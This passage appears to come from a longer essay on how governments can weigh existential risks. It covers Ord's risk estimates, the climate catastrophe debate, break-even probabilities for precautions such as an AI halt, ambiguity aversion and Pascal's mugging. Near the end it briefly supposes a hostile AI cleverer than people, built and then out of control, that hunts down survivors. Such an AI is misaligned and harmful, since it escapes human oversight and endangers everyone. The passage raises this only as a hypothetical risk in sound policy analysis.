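Ord thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, partly because people have cut emissions below the path they once seemed to be on. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had always been lower than previously thought.

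Ord found the picture for pandemics mixed. COVID-19 exposed weak institutions, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But companies developed several vaccines within a year, far faster than experts had expected. He is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone recognizes the symptoms.

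On AI, he welcomed governments' attention and worried about the race between large companies. He also took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Developers have since built agents out of language models, as he expected they could, so this is now less reassuring.

Ord published no new estimates because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought no risk had changed that much. At that precision, a risk that doubled from 10% to 20% would look unchanged. He had warned readers to trust the estimates only to the right order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* adds that people may anchor on the figures anyway.

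ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. Ord's figure for AI is less unusual than it may look, since 38% to 51% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

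Beard and colleagues found no single best method for producing such numbers. They recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise.

### Whether climate change could end humanity

Ord's low figure for climate change reflects a common view that heat alone is very unlikely to kill everyone. People live in almost every climate on Earth, and some regions would stay habitable even after extreme warming.

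In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agree that the evidence is thin but call the subject "dangerously underexplored". They worry mainly about indirect effects. Warming could cause several harvests to fail together, and the resulting hunger could contribute to wars or the collapse of states. Warming could also leave people less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They cite a study in which the yearly chance of the top four maize-producing regions losing more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

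Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that researchers already give extreme scenarios a lot of attention. Scenarios with implausibly high emissions account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. A more plausible high-emissions path leads to 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100. Published estimates put the resulting damage at roughly 2–15% of world GDP, and average incomes would still more than double in most countries.

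Burgess and colleagues are right about emissions, and Ord makes the same point. The economic argument Burgess and colleagues make is weaker, because the models behind it, such as DICE, don't include collapse. Researchers also haven't settled how likely extreme warming is. DICE projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, which is hard to reconcile with a less than 1% chance of exceeding 4°C.

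*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that catastrophe does not require extreme warming, because a fragile society could fail at a lower temperature. It lists five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, social fragility and human reactions. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe in at least one layer is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

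The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats trouble in any one layer as enough for a catastrophe, even though high emissions, for example, are not a catastrophe in themselves. If all five layers had to go wrong, the same inputs would give 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The actual risk is presumably somewhere in between, since the layers affect one another, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the 5%.

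Climate change seems very unlikely to cause extinction directly. It could contribute substantially to other catastrophes, but there seems to be no credible estimate of how much. Kemp and colleagues and their critics agree that scientists should study the worst cases, but disagree about how much to emphasize them. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, fear that too much emphasis could make people feel hopeless and do nothing.

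### The break-even probability

A government that can't estimate a risk exactly can still calculate how high it would have to be to justify a precaution.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, f the share of the risk that a programme removes and C the programme's cost. The expected benefit is p · f · L. Setting this equal to C gives the break-even probability

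p* = C / (f · L)

If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of one year's GDP, a programme that costs 0.1% of a year's GDP and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even when the catastrophe's probability is 1% (0.001 ÷ 0.1). If the loss is worth a hundred years' GDP, the programme breaks even at 0.01%.

The next table applies the formula to four policies, with a loss of a hundred years' world GDP in each case. One policy concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research aimed at making them, because immune systems and natural predators might not be able to stop them.

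| Policy | Cost, in years of world GDP | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of serious AI accidents | 0.00001 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Halting research on mirror bacteria | 0.0001 | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Limiting warming to 2°C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Halting advanced AI for ten years | 1 | 50% | 2% |

The climate cost is the $12 trillion from DICE, about a tenth of a year's world output. The other costs and all the shares are illustrative assumptions.

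The estimated cost of the AI halt is based on two assumptions, that AI would have raised annual growth by one percentage point for ten years and that the halt delays this boom by a decade. After one year, output is 1% lower than it would have been without the halt. After ten years it is 10% lower, and it catches up over the following decade. The shortfalls add up to about one year's GDP.

With these numbers, the halt passes the test if the chance of extinction from AI is 3%, the median expert's estimate, but not if it is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's. Reporting accidents passes easily at either estimate.

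The threshold for a halt also depends on how much AI would have added to growth. If AI would have added only the 0.07 percentage points a year that Acemoglu estimated, the threshold falls to 0.14%. If it would have added ten percentage points a year, the halt costs at least ten years' GDP and the threshold rises to 20% or more. People who expect little from AI should therefore find a halt cheap, but they will probably also think the danger is small. People who expect explosive growth may see a greater danger, but they should also expect a halt to cost much more.

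### What low confidence changes

Suppose an analyst has two models of a danger. The first puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the second at 10%, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the second model is right. Her weighted average is 1.09%.

Someone whose estimates of a risk average 1.09%, and who maximizes expected utility, should make the same one-off decision as she would if centuries of good records had established that risk. Low confidence is not in itself a reason to do more or less, but it does affect the average, because high estimates contribute most to it. For example, someone who cannot choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and gives each equal weight, should act on about 1 in 2,000.

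Many people do not choose this way. In the economist Daniel Ellsberg's standard example from 1961, people tend to prefer drawing from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to drawing from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins a prize. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse analyst gives the alarming model more weight in her decision than its chance of being right. If she gives it a weight of 30%, she acts as if the probability were 3.07%. In the most extreme version, she judges each option only by the model that makes it look worst.

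Suppose, unrealistically, that the evidence is the same for climate change, AI and mirror bacteria. The average probability of 1.09% is high enough to justify the 2°C limit and the halt to mirror-bacteria research, so greater caution doesn't change either decision. The AI halt isn't justified at the average, but it is at the more cautious figure of 3.07%. The climate decision would also depend on which probability is used if a collapse cost only 14 years' GDP instead of a hundred, because the threshold for action would then be about 1.4%.

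Judging policies by the worst model doesn't always favour precaution. With a 10% risk, the expected loss is ten years' GDP without an AI halt, and five years' GDP plus the cost of halting with one. Halting is therefore better if it costs one year's GDP in the worst model, but worse if it costs ten.

Kemp and colleagues recommend another rule for deep uncertainty, the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes. Taken literally, it cannot settle any of these decisions, because the worst outcome is the same with or without each policy. Civilization could still collapse at 2°C of warming, a secret laboratory could still make mirror bacteria, and a pandemic could still kill everyone during an AI halt.

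They also mention ranking policies by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcomes are equal, this rule favours the option with the better best outcome, which usually means taking no precaution. An analyst can avoid that result by assuming that a halt would be completely effective and ignoring every other danger, but then those assumptions determine the decision. Both rules ignore how much a policy reduces the probability of disaster, which is the main reason to adopt one.

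### When it pays to wait

Waiting for evidence can be better than either acting now or never acting. Suppose the analyst expects to learn from research within five years which of her two models of AI risk is right. She will then halt only if the alarming model is right, in which case halting is worth four years' GDP (0.5 × 10% × 100, minus the cost of 1). With a 10% chance of the alarming model, waiting is worth 0.4 years' GDP, while halting at once would lose about 0.5.

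If she instead gives the alarming model a 30% chance, halting at once is worth about 0.5 years' GDP and waiting is worth 1.2. Waiting is still better unless the chance that the evidence will come too late is above about 55%. For AI, evidence could come too late if companies built a dangerous system, or came to depend on one, before researchers knew how to test it.

People can halt mirror-bacteria research now and resume it if later evidence is reassuring, though this would delay some research. Carbon emissions are hard to undo, so waiting for better climate evidence commits people to further warming. Ord points out that the range of 1.5–4.5°C for climate sensitivity barely changed in forty years of research. Better evidence eventually arrived, but a government that had waited for it would have allowed forty years of emissions.

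### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even formula's threshold approaches zero as the loss L grows, so a large enough loss appears to justify any expense.

The Australian Treasury lecture cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so that makes 10²⁹ future people, whose lives would be worth 10³⁶ dollars at $10 million each. A billion-dollar programme that removed only a millionth of the risk of extinction would then break even if the probability of extinction were 10⁻²¹. Anyone with a strange theory about the end of the world could claim a probability that high. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

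One answer is to limit L. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) argues that people will not pay unlimited amounts to reduce risks to their lives, and are right not to, because they have other dangers to reduce and other things to live for. Any exact limit is hard to justify, as in the debate over Weitzman's theorem. In a study Frank cites, the economist Simon Dietz assumed that climate change could destroy at most 99% of consumption. His average social cost of carbon still ranged from $224 to $445 a tonne, depending on emissions and on his assumptions about discounting and risk.

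Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million, but this overlooks how small risks add up. If a thousand independent dangers each have a 1 in 2 million chance of happening, all of them fall below the cut-off, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 2,000.

A better reply is that, at a probability of 10⁻²¹, nobody can tell whether the programme's effect, f, is to raise or lower the risk of extinction. If an analyst has no evidence for either direction, the possibilities roughly cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil. She should fund the programme only if she has some reason to think it helps.

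None of this defeats the case for AI safety or pandemic prevention. Most of the disputed estimates are between 0.1% and 10%, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. Critics who think the true probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion may be right, but they need to argue for that number before objecting that advocates rely on tiny probabilities.

### Precautions that go wrong

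A precaution can also cause a catastrophe. If it adds a probability q of an equally bad outcome, the break-even probability becomes

p* = C / (f · L) + q / f

If enforcing the AI halt added a 0.5% chance of a ruinous war, the threshold for acting would rise from 2% to 3%. Precautions with low thresholds are even more sensitive to side effects. If halting mirror-bacteria research added a one-in-a-million risk, its threshold would double, from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 250,000.

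Putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet is the clearest climate example. Kemp and colleagues cite an analysis in which this would probably be better than the warming it offset, but its worst outcomes might be worse. If a war or another disaster stopped the injections, the warming they had been offsetting would return abruptly, when people were least able to cope.

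Fear can also lead governments to adopt cruel or careless policies. Burgess and colleagues note that exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization and abortion in several countries. They also cite Sri Lanka, whose government abruptly banned synthetic fertilizers and pesticides in 2021 out of concern about pollution, helping to cause an agricultural crisis. Kemp and colleagues answer that open discussion of nuclear winter strengthened disarmament campaigns and did not lead to dictatorship. Fear can have either effect, so an analyst should examine how a government would carry out the policy before setting q to zero.

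Some precautions have little downside. Ord favours better air filters in schools and offices because they would work against unknown pathogens, need little cooperation from the public and reduce ordinary flu. The filters would also be hard to turn into a weapon.

### Why the risks cannot be judged one at a time

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it may be a mistake to adopt every precaution that passes its own cost-benefit test.

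Consider three dangers that would each reduce consumption. People would give up 20% of their consumption permanently to eliminate any one of them, and eliminating it would cost 15%. Each programme is worthwhile alone. But in Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits of several programmes add up, while their costs multiply as people become poorer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the gain from eliminating n of these dangers, expressed as a permanent rise in consumption, is

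(1 + 0.25n) · 0.85ⁿ − 1

The 0.25 comes from the 20% that people would pay, since 1/(1 − 0.2) is 1.25. Eliminating one danger is as good as a 6.3% rise in consumption, eliminating two is as good as an 8.4% rise, and eliminating all three is as good as a 7.5% rise. The best choice is therefore to eliminate two and accept the third. Comparing only the whole package with doing nothing would miss this, because eliminating all three is still better than doing nothing.

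The effect matters for large programmes but is negligible for precautions that each cost a thousandth of GDP. For example, Jones's calculation that AI safety could justify spending 15.8% of GDP cannot simply be added to equally large budgets for climate and biosecurity.

Extinction risks can interact in the opposite way, so that removing one makes removing another more valuable. If humanity faced two independent risks of 50% each, removing one would raise its chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other would then raise it from 50% to 100%. This effect is also small when the risks are a few per cent.

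### One standard of proof

Governments get the numbers for such calculations from scientists and economists, who have to decide how much evidence is enough to report a danger. Frank describes an old dispute about this. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that a scientist should demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a belt buckle is sound, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences.

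Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive but hard to follow completely. An economist has to choose a model and a prior before she can report any probability, and these choices can make a catastrophe look likely or negligible. Frank therefore argues that advisers may have a duty to prefer the fat-tailed model, as Weitzman does, if both it and the thin-tailed model meet scientific standards.

This goes too far if it means reporting only the cautious model. Suppose an adviser triples a 1% estimate to be safe, and a minister triples it again for the same reason. The minister then acts on 9%, and neither of them knows how much of that figure is based on evidence. Reporting both models, with the reasons for and against each, gives the minister the same warning and lets someone the public can hold responsible decide how cautious to be.

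People also judge these dangers by different standards. Some reject a 10% estimate for AI because it rests on expert opinion, yet accept a precise figure for economic losses at 4°C of warming that also rests on expert opinion. Others dismiss extinction from climate change because nobody has described each step that would lead to it, yet accept an argument about AI in which several steps are equally uncertain.

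Some differences in treatment are justified. The usual argument that humans are hard to wipe out is weaker against a hostile AI cleverer than people, because it might look for survivors, which a heatwave or a natural virus does not do. But this applies only if someone builds such a system and loses control of it, and those steps need separate evidence.

Evidence of the same quality should give us the same confidence whatever the danger, but the probability that justifies action should depend on how much we give up by acting. Astronomers have found 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one hits the Earth this century at 1 in 120,000. Looking for them was sensible even though the risk was tiny, because telescopes are cheap. A ten-year halt to advanced AI would mean giving up far more, so justifying it requires a much higher probability of harm, and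 therefore a much stronger argument.

Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans for catastrophic risks once adequate evidence supports the assessments. This is sound advice for expensive policies, but applying it to everything would delay planning longest for the least understood dangers. They also advise governments to plan for uncertainty that research cannot resolve. They list no measures for responding to an AI catastrophe or recovering from one, because its possible course is so unclear. But emergency food stocks and backup communications would be useful in many kinds of disaster, and a government can prepare them without first deciding which disaster is most likely.
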